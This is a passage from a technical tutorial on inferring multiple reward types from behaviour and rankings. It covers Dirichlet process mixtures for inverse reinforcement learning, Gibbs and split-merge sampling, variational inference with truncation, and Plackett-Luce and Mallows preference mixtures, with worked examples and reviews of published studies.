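For example, suppose our driver is alone in a new type with reward (0, 0, 0), which predicts 3.33 trips by each road. The gradient is the observed counts minus the predicted counts, or (3.67, −1.33, −2.33). The normal prior adds nothing to it because the reward is at the prior's centre. With τ = 0.5, the proposal is centred on (0.46, −0.17, −0.29), with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each road. If the noise were zero, the proposal would raise log f by 1.86. The correction subtracts 1.32, leaving 0.54, which is positive, so the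 sampler would certainly accept.

In a problem with several states, the gradient also depends on how Q changes with the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to a feature's weight is the expected discounted total of that feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the optimal policy. Once planning has found this policy, solving a set of linear equations gives all these totals.

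### How a diffuse base distribution discourages new types

A very spread-out G0 can make the sampler much less likely to open a new type, even if the analyst chose it to express no opinion about rewards. If the standard deviation of each road's reward is 10 instead of 1, the probability of the driver's record under a new type falls from 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability of opening a new type falls from 3.4% to 0.13%. At a standard deviation of 100, the probability of opening a new type is about 0.001%. These probabilities fall because most rewards drawn from such a wide distribution describe people who take one road almost every time, and this driver used all three.

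Each further tenfold increase in the standard deviation divides the probability of the record by about 100, because the record constrains two differences between rewards. If it constrained 16 weights equally well, the same increase would divide the probability by 10¹⁶. This penalty comes from the model, so a better sampler cannot remove it. An analyst should choose the width of G0 as carefully as α and check how the number of types changes with that width.

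A wide G0 also makes it harder for the sampler to find types that the posterior favours. Suppose the tenth driver had taken the main road eight times and each other road once. With a standard deviation of 10, the posterior probability that this driver needs a new type is 99.9%, given the other nine drivers' types. But the record is about 1/140 as probable under an average draw from G0 as under the best-fitting reward. In the route problem, the sampler can accept a mediocre reward and improve it later, but with 16 weights, even a mediocre reward may be rare among draws from G0.

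Proposing new types more often helps, and so does proposing better rewards for them. Neal's Algorithm 7 proposes a new type every time it updates a driver who shares a type with others, and multiplies the acceptance ratio by α/(n − 1) to compensate. The sampler could also draw the new reward from a distribution q centred on a quick fit to the driver's record. The acceptance ratio would then need the extra factor G0(r)/q(r), with the inverse factor for the reverse move.

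### Counting the planning solves

The simplest way to reduce planning is to store the policy for each type's current reward. The sampler then only has to plan when it proposes a reward it has not solved before.

The table shows the number of planning solves in one sweep for 100 drivers in five types, with α = 1 and one reward proposal per type. The counts leave out the small saving when a driver is alone in a type.

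| Label updates | Solves without stored policies | Solves with stored policies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 5, one proposal per driver | up to 210 | about 6 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 1 | about 610 | about 105 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 2 | about 710 | about 205 |

Algorithm 5 needs so few solves because it proposes a new type only once per sweep on average, while Algorithm 8 with m = 1 tests about 100 new rewards per sweep. Both methods test the same number of new rewards per planning solve. Sweeps with few solves work well when the chain already has roughly the right types and needs to refine their rewards, but a chain that has missed a type may take many such sweeps to find it. Candidate draws from G0 do not depend on the data, so an analyst can solve a large batch of them in parallel before the run starts and use each one once.

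Choi and Kim report that their sampler converged much sooner than the expectation-maximisation method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues on a small grid problem with ten trajectories per reward. The expectation-maximisation method solves a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every type in each round, whereas the sampler takes one gradient-guided step per type.

Each solve can also take less computation if planning starts from a good guess. The usual method, value iteration, repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and each application, or backup, multiplies the maximum possible error by γ. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a Q that starts at zero could be off by as much as 20, and reducing the error to 0.01 could take 149 backups. If the new reward differs from the previous one by at most 0.01 in any state, the previous Q is off by at most 0.2, and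 59 backups are enough. Starting from the previous Q, called a warm start, helps with small reward updates but not with new types, whose rewards may be far from any earlier one. The stopping tolerance should be strict, or the likelihood of the same reward will depend on where planning started.

### Reusing solutions from earlier in the run

Economists face the same problem when they estimate the preferences of people or firms that plan ahead. Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, save planning time by solving the model gradually during the sampling. Their method keeps the value functions from recent iterations, where a value function V(s) gives the expected future reward from each state. For a newly proposed reward r, it first computes a weighted average:

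V̂(s; r) = Σ V_l(s) × K(r − r_l) / Σ K(r − r_l)

The sums run over the N most recent iterations, r_l is the reward proposed in iteration l, and K gives the most weight to earlier rewards close to r. One Bellman backup of V̂, instead of the hundreds a full solution might need, then gives the action values for the likelihood and a new value function to store.

The early value functions are inaccurate, but the sampler keeps returning to the same regions of reward space, and each return adds another backup to those already done there. Imai and colleagues prove that the approximate values converge to the true ones and the draws converge to the correct posterior. Their proof requires a bounded set of parameters, proposals that can reach all of it, and a number of stored iterations that grows as the width of K shrinks. The proof is unusual because each step depends on value functions from long ago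 as well as on the current state, so the process isn't a Markov chain.

Ching, Imai and colleagues (2012), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, measured the time saved by reusing past solutions in a simulation of shoppers who choose between two supermarkets with loyalty cards. When all 1,000 shoppers had the same preferences, storing 1,000 past solutions made each iteration slower at discount factors of 0.6 and 0.8, because averaging the stored solutions took longer than planning. When shoppers differed in how much they valued one of the loyalty gifts, each shopper needed a separate solution, and the method was faster at every discount factor. At 0.98, an iteration took 18.4 seconds instead of 613, so a run of 10,000 iterations would take just over two days instead of about 70.

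None of the reward mixtures discussed so far uses this method, although it seems to suit them. The value function depends on the reward and not on which demonstrators belong to the type, so all types could share one store of past solutions. New types are again the weak point, because a reward drawn from a wide G0 may be far from every stored one. The average would then be least accurate when the sampler decides whether to open a type. It would be safer to plan in full for new types and use stored solutions for small reward changes. The convergence proof would also need to be extended, because it assumes a fixed number of parameters and because a normal G0 allows unbounded rewards.

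As the number of reward weights grows, past rewards also become more thinly spread, so fewer lie close to any new one. Ching and colleagues suggest comparing the approximation with an exact solution about every 1,000 iterations and storing more past solutions if the two differ too much.

### Splitting and merging whole types

Even with fast planning, the chain can get stuck. Algorithms 5 and 8 move one driver at a time, which makes merged types hard to separate. Suppose 50 motorway lovers and 50 coast lovers, with five trips each, all share the compromise reward (1.43, 0, 1.43). Separating the two groups would raise the log posterior by about 75 nats. But moving a single coast lover to a new type with the right reward raises the log likelihood by only 1.5 nats on average, less than the prior penalty of 4.6 nats.

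Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, add moves that change whole types at once. Applied to drivers, each attempt works as follows:

1. Pick two drivers at random. If they share a type, try to split it. If they belong to different types, try to merge them.
2. For a split, put the two drivers in separate types and assign the other members between them at random. Give each new type a reward drawn from G0.
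3. Improve this random split with several rounds of updates that move members only between the two new types and adjust only their rewards. The result is called the launch state.
4. Make one more round of updates from the launch state, and record the probability of its outcome. This is the proposed split.
5. For a merge, put all the members in one type and prepare its reward in the same way.
6. Accept or reject with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, using the probabilities of the proposed move and its reverse.

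The preparatory rounds make a sensible split much more likely than a purely random one would be. The prior part of the acceptance ratio for splitting a type of n members into groups of n_1 and n_2 is

α × (n_1 − 1)! (n_2 − 1)! / (n − 1)! × G0(r_1) G0(r_2) / G0(r)

where r_1 and r_2 are the new rewards, r is the old one, and G0(·) denotes prior density.

Jain and Neal's version requires conditional conjugacy, meaning that each of a component's parameters must have a known, easily sampled distribution when the others are fixed. Reward weights under the softmax rule do not meet this condition. But only the final round needs a proposal density that can be calculated, and the preparatory rounds can use other valid updates. For rewards, Langevin updates could prepare the launch state, and the final rewards could then be drawn from normal distributions centred on it. With five preparatory rounds,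 an attempt would need about 20 planning solves, including those for the reverse move. By the earlier count, that is more than three sweeps of Algorithm 5 require, but only a fifth of what one sweep of Algorithm 8 requires.

Jain and Neal tested the split–merge sampler on six body measurements of 74 beetles from three species, without using the species labels. They compared it with Algorithm 8 with three candidates, starting both with all the beetles in one component. The split–merge sampler found three main clusters of about the right sizes within 20 iterations, while Algorithm 8 still had all the beetles in one component after 5,000. When they changed the prior to match the data better, Algorithm 8 found the three species almost immediately, but then got stuck in an improbable arrangement with two components. They recommend alternating split–merge moves, which make large changes, with ordinary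 updates, which make small corrections.

### Checking convergence

A stable type count does not show that the chain has converged. In the first beetle run, Algorithm 8 gave a steady count of one, which was wrong. To diagnose the problem, Jain and Neal started Algorithm 8 from a typical three-component arrangement found by the split–merge sampler. The chain stayed there, which indicated that the arrangement had high posterior probability. They also found that Algorithm 8 performed better when it started with every beetle in a separate component.

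An analyst should run several chains, some starting with all drivers in one type and others with each driver in a separate type. If the chains differ in the number of types, the size of the largest type, or how often particular drivers share a type, they have not run long enough. Two types can swap labels during a run, so these checks should use quantities that do not depend on the labels. Dividing the number of sweeps by the autocorrelation time gives the approximate number of independent draws that would carry the same information. For example, 5,000 sweeps with an autocorrelation time of 50 are equivalent to about 100 independent draws.

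We can also check the label-update code without any planning. If we set every likelihood to 1, the sampler should reproduce the prior. For 100 drivers with α = 1, the average number of types should be close to 5.2.

### A recent implementation

A recent sampler by Katupilla and Lakshminath bases its label updates on Algorithm 8 with a single candidate, but they do not mention keeping the current reward of a trajectory that is alone in its type. If the code draws a fresh reward instead, it has the flaw that Neal described. The reward updates use a random walk without gradients. Each planning call makes 100 Bellman backups, which leaves at most 0.6% of the initial error at their discount factor of 0.95.

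The test problem is a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured objects. The reward depends on 16 yes-or-no features that record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. In the first experiment, ten trajectories came from an agent that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and ten from an agent with the opposite preferences. Each trajectory had 20 steps, and β was 5.

With α = 5, the chain had three types after 300 sweeps, and the adjusted Rand index was 0.458. In the main run, also with α = 5, it had the correct two types after 500 sweeps and an index of 1.000. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needs more than 300 sweeps to escape an intermediate arrangement. But they also report that the main run reached two types after about 250 sweeps, and a separate run with only 100 sweeps had an index of 0.800. Results from single runs evidently vary a lot. The paper's conclusion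 describes α = 5 as robustly recovering two types, yet none of the settings in its sensitivity tests did so at 300 sweeps:

| α | Types after 300 sweeps | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

Chains that have not converged can give the same answer because they are stuck in the same place, so the first three rows do not establish that the posterior is insensitive to α.

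The grouping was perfect, but the reward estimates were inaccurate. With reward vectors scaled to length one, the average distance between a true vector and the nearest estimate was 1.355, close to the 1.414 between vectors at right angles. The small random-walk steps may be partly responsible. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, a weight that the data hardly affect would move by only about 0.22 in 500 steps, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1, so it would stay close to its initial random value. Some weights had no effect on behaviour because the default grid contained no blue or yellow objects. The "blue-lover" therefore only avoided red, which also made the two agents easy to tell apart.

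In the second experiment, Katupilla and Lakshminath added ten trajectories from an agent that sought black objects and avoided green ones. They say the sampler found the correct three types in all runs, but the index was only 0.58. On another grid, which contained red, blue and black objects, the index was 0.48. They report that the chain on that grid had three types only between about sweeps 150 and 250 and "cannot sustain the partition", because it repeatedly merged the blue and black types. This is hard to reconcile with a correct count in all runs.

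Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the merging of the two types to the environment, where the types often behaved alike, and rule out the sampler. Their evidence doesn't settle this. Starting a chain from the true grouping, as in Jain and Neal's check, would help to show whether the merged grouping has higher posterior probability or the sampler failed to keep the types apart. They list split–merge moves as future work.

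They also tried to speed up the sampler by dividing the 20 trajectories of the first experiment among several processors. Each one updated its own labels and rewards, and the program combined the results after every sweep:

| Workers | Seconds for 100 sweeps | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 0.035 |

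The program treated two types as the same only if every reward weight matched to within 10⁻⁶. Because each worker changed the rewards independently, copies of the same type soon differed by more than this, and the program counted them separately. With 16 workers, it reported 16 to 18 types among 20 trajectories from only two types.

Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating all the rewards in one place and sending them back to the workers. That would fix the duplicate types, but the label updates would still be approximate because each label depends on the current type sizes under the Chinese restaurant process, and workers updating labels at the same time use out-of-date sizes. Labels become independent only if the sampler also draws explicit weights for the types, as in the stick-breaking construction. A simpler use of 16 processors is to run 16 separate chains from different starting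 points, which needs no merging and provides the convergence check that these experiments lacked.

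## Fitting a truncated model by variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation instead of sampling. The analyst chooses a family of distributions that are easy to work with and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually faster than sampling, and it is easier to tell when to stop, but even the closest member may match the posterior poorly.

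### The truncated family

Blei and Jordan (2006), in *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, worked this out for the stick-breaking construction. Applied to drivers, the unknowns are the stick fractions v, the components' reward functions r and the drivers' component labels z. The approximation is

q(v, r, z) = Π Beta(v_t; c_t, d_t) × Π q_t(r_t) × Π q_i(z_i)

The first product runs over components 1 to T − 1, the second over components 1 to T, and the third over drivers. Setting v_T = 1 gives the last component all the remaining stick, so q uses only T components. The model still has infinitely many components because Blei and Jordan truncate only the approximation. The product form also treats the unknowns as independent, although they are dependent in the true posterior.

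The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. Calculating it directly would require p(D), the probability of the data averaged over every grouping and every reward. But the q with the smallest divergence also maximises

L(q) = E[log p(D, v, r, z)] − E[log q(v, r, z)]

where the expectations are over q. L(q) never exceeds log p(D), and the gap between them is the divergence. This is why L(q) is called the evidence lower bound.

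### Updating the sticks and the labels

The algorithm improves one factor of q at a time while holding the others fixed. Let φ_it be the probability that q gives to driver i having component t. The updates for the stick fractions are

c_t = 1 + Σ φ_it

d_t = α + Σ φ_ij

where the first sum is over drivers and the second is over drivers and all components j later than t. These are the usual Beta updates, with expected numbers of drivers in place of counts. The label probabilities are then

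φ_it ∝ exp{E[log v_t] + Σ E[log(1 − v_j)] + E[log P(D_i | r_t)]}

with the sum over components j before t. The first two expectations have simple formulas. For example, E[log v_t] = ψ(c_t) − ψ(c_t + d_t), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Blei and Jordan also give an update for α under a gamma hyperprior.

The driver from the sampling example made seven trips by motorway, two by main road and one by coast. Suppose that T = 3 and α = 1, that six other drivers are in the motorway component and three are in the coast component, and that this driver starts in the coast component by mistake. For simplicity, we fix the two rewards at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The stick updates give (c_1, d_1) = (7, 5) and (c_2, d_2) = (5, 1), and the stick terms in the label update give the three components weights of 0.57, 0.32 and 0.04. After multiplying by the likelihoods, the driver has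 a 99.97% chance of belonging to the motorway component and a 0.03% chance of belonging to the empty third component.

The Gibbs sampler gave this driver a 3.4% chance of opening a new type. Most of the difference arises because the variational update uses the average of the log probability instead of the log of the average probability. Over rewards drawn from a standard normal G0, the driver's record has an average probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the average log probability is −13.9, which corresponds to a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷. If G0 has a standard deviation of 10, the two figures are 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and about 10⁻³⁷. A driver therefore has almost no chance of being assigned to an empty component, and ordinary updates rarely find a type missing from the starting labels.

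### The reward update needs planning

Blei and Jordan assume that G0 is conjugate to the likelihood, so updating a component means adding expected data summaries to the parameters of its prior. They warn that a simple update may not exist without conjugacy. None exists for rewards, because evaluating E[log P(D_i | r_t)] means averaging a log probability over all rewards in the support of q_t, and each reward requires solving a separate planning problem.

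One remedy is to make q_t a normal distribution and adjust its mean and spread by gradient steps. The analyst draws a few rewards from q_t, plans for each, and averages the gradients of the log likelihood, weighting each driver's contribution by φ_it. With 20 components and five draws from each, one round takes 100 planning solves whether there are 100 drivers or 10,000, but the number of solves in a sweep of Algorithm 8 grows with the number of drivers.

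Replacing q_t with a single best reward takes less computation, about one solve per component for each gradient step. This is close to expectation-maximisation with a Dirichlet process prior on the weights, but it loses the averaging over rewards that discourages unnecessary types. For our driver, averaging over a G0 with a standard deviation of 10 makes the record 5.2 nats less probable than it is under the best-fitting reward. With a point estimate, the only penalty for moving an empty component's reward from zero to the best fit is the drop in prior density, about 0.01 nats. An analyst who uses point estimates should therefore be especially sceptical of small types.

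No published Dirichlet process mixture of reward functions appears to be fully variational. The most recent reward mixture, by Katupilla and Lakshminath, uses Gibbs sampling, and their plans for future work do not include a variational version. The parts exist separately. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a variational distribution over rewards, but it has no types and uses a surrogate loss in place of the expected log likelihood. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden variable for each user from pairwise preferences and makes the reward depend on it. In a toy problem with four kinds of annotator, it recovered all four reward functions.

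In *A Variational Infinite Mixture for Probabilistic Inverse Dynamics Learning*, Abdulsamad, Nickl and colleagues (2020) also used a truncated q, fitting an infinite mixture to learn the forces needed to move a real robot arm. The arm then followed its planned path more accurately. The mixture's components are linear regressions with conjugate priors, so no update required planning.

### How many components to keep

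The truncation level T should be high enough that the data leave some components unused. Ishwaran and James, in *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors*, studied what happens when the analyst truncates the prior itself at N components. They bound the distance between the distributions of the data under the truncated and full models:

distance ≤ 4 × (1 − E[(w_1 + … + w_{N−1})^n]) ≈ 4n × exp(−(N − 1)/α)

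The distance is the total absolute difference between the two densities, so it can't exceed 2. The expectation is the probability that all n drivers come from the first N − 1 components, so the bound is four times the probability that at least one comes from a later component.

With α = 1 and n = 1,000, the approximation gives about 0.5 for ten components and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for twenty. These figures are too low because the approximation is poor when α is small. It shrinks the stick by a factor of e at each break, but at α = 1 the stick's average length only halves. The exact bound is about 1.4 for ten components, which is almost no guarantee, and 0.007 for twenty.

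A safer formula is 4n × (α/(1 + α))^(N−1), which is never below the exact bound. For 1,000 drivers, it falls below 0.01 at 20 components when α = 1 and at 72 when α = 5. It grows in proportion to n but shrinks exponentially in N, so a much larger population needs only a few more components. Neither formula bounds the error in the posterior. A later section describes a 2026 result on that error.

Blei and Jordan's truncation has the awkward side effect of giving the last component all of the leftover stick. Hughes and Sudderth, in *Memoized Online Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, instead forbid labels beyond T and leave v_T free. In the route example, this would cut the third component's weight from 0.04 to about 0.015. It also keeps a solution with T components available when the analyst adds another component, so the best achievable bound can't get worse.

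### Local optima and false confidence

Each update raises L(q) or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. For example, if all drivers start with the same label probabilities, the updates fit every component to the same pooled record and may never separate motorway lovers from coast lovers. Blei and Jordan initialize the algorithm by adding the observations one at a time in random order, repeat this several times, and keep the run with the highest bound.

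On simulated normal data, the variational method was faster than two Gibbs samplers and predicted new points about as well. In 50 dimensions, the average log probability of held-out data was −1,151 for the variational method and −1,149 and −1,147 for the samplers, with standard errors of about 15. Fitting the model to 5,000 news photographs took four hours, enough time for only 16 sweeps of Gibbs sampling. With the model truncated at T = 150 components, the fit used 79.

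A model that predicts well can still give unreliable uncertainty about types. Suppose the posterior gives a 49.5% chance that two drivers both belong to a rare type, a 49.5% chance that neither does, and a 1% chance that only one does. Each driver then has a 50% chance of belonging to the type. But q treats the labels as independent, so giving each driver 50% would put half its probability on groupings in which only one belongs. The closest q gives both drivers about 99% or both about 1%. Abdulsamad, Nickl and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Hierarchical Mixtures for Probabilistic Learning of Inverse Dynamics*, describe this as locking on to one mode of the posterior.

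Restarts would find both answers, with equal bounds. Keeping only the best run would hide the disagreement, so the analyst should compare the groupings from all runs whose bounds are close. The analyst should not rely on the fitted label probabilities alone to report how certain the types are.

### Birth and merge moves

Hughes and Sudderth escape local optima by adding and removing whole components, much as split–merge moves do in sampling. A birth takes two passes through the data:

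1. Choose a component and collect observations that have more than a 10% chance of belonging to it.
2. Fit a fresh mixture, with ten components in their experiments, to these observations alone.
3. Add all the new components to the model and update every observation's label probabilities.

The algorithm accepts every birth without checking the bound L(q), and relies on merges to remove unnecessary components. A merge adds together two components' label probabilities, and the algorithm keeps the result only if L(q) rises.

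Hughes and Sudderth tested the birth–merge method on 100,000 artificial image patches from eight equally common components. All ten runs started with one component and found all eight. A standard method that learned from random batches, with T fixed at 25, did not find the eight components even in its best runs. When Hughes and Sudderth judged each birth–merge method's merge on a single batch of 1,000 patches instead of all the data, all five runs collapsed to one component.

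A model with a higher bound can still have components that don't match the categories people care about. On 60,000 images of the ten handwritten digits, the birth–merge method grew the model to more than 80 components, because people write each digit in several styles.

Later work has reduced the computation that birth and merge moves need. *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* (2026) found that births adding only one to three components worked well for sorting machine failures into types. *Federated Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) reports that more merges succeed when the algorithm proposes merging components with correlated parameters instead of random pairs.

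For reward types, a birth could start with the members of a merged type, such as the 50 motorway lovers and 50 coast lovers that one-at-a-time sampling failed to separate. Merges would take more computation than in Hughes and Sudderth's models, where adding two components' data summaries immediately gives the merged component's parameters. Counts of actions in each state can also be added, but fitting a reward to the combined counts requires solving a further series of planning problems.

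### A shared reward network with a growing set of types

Some methods leave the number of types open but estimate one best reward for each. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* turns the problem into a single optimisation and replaces the full Dirichlet process prior with a term that favours concentrating the weights on few types. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) keep the Chinese restaurant process and represent the rewards with a neural network. They reject variational inference for networks of this size because it restricts the form of the data distribution and requires truncation, and full sampling because it is too slow.

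Their network has a shared base of five hidden layers, with 256 units each, that maps a state description to reward features. Each type has its own linear output, or head, that weights these features. All the trajectories help train the base, and adding a type requires only a new head.

The first algorithm uses stochastic expectation-maximisation. For each trajectory, it does the following:

1. Create a new head with random weights and plan for it.
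2. Calculate the probabilities of the existing types and the new one as in Gibbs sampling, but with the new head's likelihood in place of the average over G0.
3. Draw one label from these probabilities and delete any empty types.
4. Take a gradient step on the network, weighting each head by its probability from step 2.

The second algorithm uses Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation. It updates labels as Neal's Algorithm 5 does, so it plans for a new head only when it proposes one. Each pass is faster than a pass of the stochastic version, but the stochastic version took less time overall because it converged in fewer passes.

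The stochastic version, as published, has a problem similar to the one Neal identified. When a trajectory is the only one in its type, that type gets zero probability, so the trajectory must join another type or start again with a random head. In the Monte Carlo version, it can stay where it is if the algorithm rejects the proposal.

Bighashdel and colleagues tested both versions in three environments:

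| Environment | Grid | What determines the reward | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 8 × 8 | Weighted sum of indicators for 2 × 2 regions | 40 |
| M-ObjectWorld | 32 × 32 | Distances to objects of two colours | 8 |
| M-BinaryWorld | 32 × 32 | Whether four or five neighbouring cells have a given colour | 8 |

In the two larger environments, the reward types assign +5, 0 and −10 to three kinds of cell in different orders. Success was measured by the expected value difference, which is the value lost under the true reward by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. With three true types and α = 1, both versions lost less value than Choi and Kim's sampler and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method with two, three or four types. They also did better when the learned rewards were applied to new random grids. The advantage was largest in the two environments with nonlinear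 rewards, which Choi and Kim's weighted sums of features cannot represent, so the comparison with their sampler there tests the network as well as the treatment of types.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the number of types by fixing it at two or five in the same network. The true number in M-BinaryWorld varied from one to six, with 16 trajectories of each type. The fixed versions did worse when their number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number.

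The best results came with α between 0.5 and 1. Lower α produced fewer types and higher α produced more, and both increased the value lost. The test had 48 trajectories from three types. For 48 trajectories, the expected number of types under the Chinese restaurant process is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1. The best settings were therefore those with a prior mean roughly equal to the true number of types, and an analyst who does not know that number could not choose α this way.

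## Fitting types to rankings and pairwise comparisons

Planning takes most of the computation in the methods above, because actions reveal what people want only through their long-run consequences. An analyst can avoid planning by asking people to rank options or say which of two they prefer. An answer leads to no further states, so Q equals the reward and the probability of an answer is easy to compute. The prior on groupings stays the same.

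### Three models of stated preferences

The Bradley–Terry model describes a choice between two options. Each option k has a positive worth w_k, which equals exp(βr_k) in the earlier notation, and

P(A preferred to B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

A motorway lover with rewards (2, 0, 0) and β = 1 gives the motorway a worth of 7.4 and each of the other two roads a worth of 1. This driver prefers the motorway to the coast road with probability 7.4/8.4, or 0.88.

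The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. Each pick has probability equal to the option's worth divided by the total worth of the options still available, and the ranking's probability is the product of these. The same driver ranks the motorway first, the coast second and the main road third with probability 7.4/9.4 × 1/2, or 0.39. If people list only their top few options, the product includes only those picks.

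The Mallows model has no worths. It has a central ordering, and a ranking becomes less likely the more it departs from that ordering. The version in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) is

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the opposite order to the centre, φ is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With three routes and φ = 0.5, the central ordering has probability 0.38. The two orderings one swap away have 0.19 each, the two that are two swaps away have 0.10 each, and the reverse ordering has 0.05.

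In a Dirichlet process mixture, each type has its own worths, or its own central ordering and φ, drawn from G0. If G0 treats all the options alike, every ranking is equally likely under a new type before it has any members, so a top-t list from n options has probability (n − t)!/n!. This formula replaces the integral over G0 that was hard to compute for reward functions.

Suppose six drivers belong to a Mallows type centred on the ranking motorway, main road, coast, and three belong to a type centred on the reverse, with φ = 0.5 and α = 1. A tenth driver gives the reverse ranking. The weights are 6 × 0.05 for the motorway type, 3 × 0.38 for the coast type and 1 × 1/6 for a new type, which give probabilities of 18%, 72% and 10%. The driver's ranking matches the coast type's centre exactly, but the assignment remains uncertain because one ranking of three routes is weak evidence.

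### Irish degree applications: a Plackett–Luce mixture

Caron, Teh and Murphy (2012), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, made the worths easy to sample by treating each ranking as a race. Option k arrives after a random time that has an exponential distribution with rate w_k, so options with high worth tend to arrive early. The order of arrival then follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly. Nobody observes the times, so the sampler draws the gap before each arrival from an exponential distribution whose rate is the total worth of the options still to come. Given these gaps, a Gamma(a, b) prior on each worth leads to another gamma distribution:

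w_k ~ Gamma(a + n_k, b + T_k)

Here n_k is the number of the type's lists that include option k, and T_k is the total time that option k spent waiting.

For example, suppose a type's only member ranks the coast first, the main road second and the motorway third, and all three worths are currently 1. The gaps have means of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If each gap equals its mean, the waiting times are 0.33 for the coast, 0.83 for the main road and 1.83 for the motorway. With a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the new worths have means of 1.5, 1.09 and 0.71. This update needs no gradient or accept–reject step.

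Caron and colleagues also allowed infinitely many options, because Irish colleges keep adding degree programmes. As with the nested Dirichlet process, types that drew their programmes independently from a continuous distribution would have none in common. Any two applicants who listed the same programme would then have to share a type, and the model would end up with a few huge types. To prevent this, the model bases every type's worths on a common parent set, v_k. For each type and programme, it draws a count u from a Poisson distribution with mean ωv_k, then draws the worth from Gamma(u, 1 + ω). A larger ω keeps the types closer to the parent.

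Caron and colleagues used the applications of all 53,757 people who applied through Ireland's central admissions office in 2000. Each applicant ranked up to ten of 533 programmes. After 20,000 sweeps, they chose a representative grouping in which 26 types had more than ten members. Of these, 25 had between 1,225 and 3,325 members, and the other had 47. Some types shared a subject, such as medicine, law or construction. Others shared a place. The Cork type, for example, included arts, computing, commerce and law programmes, nearly all in that city. Computer science split into one type for Dublin and another for the rest of the country.

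The grouping is relevant to a public debate about whether Irish students choose courses for their prestige. Medicine and law both demanded very high exam scores, so prestige-seekers should have listed them together, but no type combined the two. Members also agreed more in some types than in others. In the main teacher-training type, the three most popular programmes together had a 56% chance of being an applicant's first choice, compared with 23% in the computing type outside Dublin.

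Gormley and Murphy had earlier fitted a finite Plackett–Luce mixture and chosen the number of components by BIC. Caron and colleagues point out that BIC's penalty for each component kept that analysis from finding small groups. With 533 programmes, one more component adds 532 free worths and a weight, so BIC favours it only if it raises the log likelihood by about 2,900 nats. A group of 1,225 applicants could reach that total with a gain of 2.4 nats each, but a group of 47 would need 62 nats each, about the difference between predicting someone's top ten with certainty and guessing it at random.

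### The same applications under a generalised Mallows mixture

Meilă and Chen (2012), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models*, analysed the same applications with a model that builds a ranking in stages. At stage j, the person picks one of the remaining options, and s_j is the number of remaining options that the central ordering places above it. The model makes P(s_j = k) proportional to exp(−θ_j k). If the central ordering is motorway, main road, coast and a driver ranks coast, motorway, main road, then s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 0. With both θs at 0.69, the driver's ranking has probability 1/7 × 2/3, or 0.10, the same as in the ordinary Mallows model with φ = 0.5. Separate θs let the model represent people who agree about their favourites but differ lower down the ranking.

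The first sampler, Slice-Gibbs, updates labels by ordinary Gibbs sampling, using the (n − t)!/n! formula for a new type. It then draws each central ordering one position at a time, from counts of how often members placed one option ahead of another. The θs have no standard distribution, so it draws them by slice sampling, which needs the density only up to a constant. The second sampler, Beta-Gibbs, averages over the θs when it updates labels, using a formula that would be exact with infinitely many options. In tests on 5,000 rankings from ten types, Beta-Gibbs approached the true grouping much faster. But its approximation makes joining a small type too likely, which is a drawback when the goal is to count types.

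Meilă and Chen fitted joke ratings, using each person's top five of 70 jokes, and found between four and nine types in ten trials. The concentration parameters θ were only 0.03 to 0.06, which means that members of a type agreed only weakly. At θ = 0.05, about 5% of a type's members rank the top joke in its central ranking first, compared with 1.4% by chance.

For the Irish data they set α to 100 to get finer groups, while Caron and colleagues learned α from the data. The expected numbers in the table come from the Chinese restaurant process with 53,757 people.

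| | Plackett–Luce mixture | Generalised Mallows mixture |
|---|---|---|
| α | learned, between 2 and 5 | fixed at 100 |
| Expected types under the prior | 21 to 47 | 629 |
| Types found | about 35 | 177 in one run, 114 of them with one member |
| Types with at least 1% of applicants | 25 | 23 to 27 |

The two analyses find nearly the same number of large types despite very different priors and ranking models, but their totals differ because the total depends on tiny types. Even the figure of 35 is uncertain, because the 26 types that Caron and colleagues list leave out 177 applicants, who must belong to at least 18 further types of ten or fewer applicants each. An analyst could reasonably report about 25 large types here, but not a total.

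### Graded worth or distance from a centre

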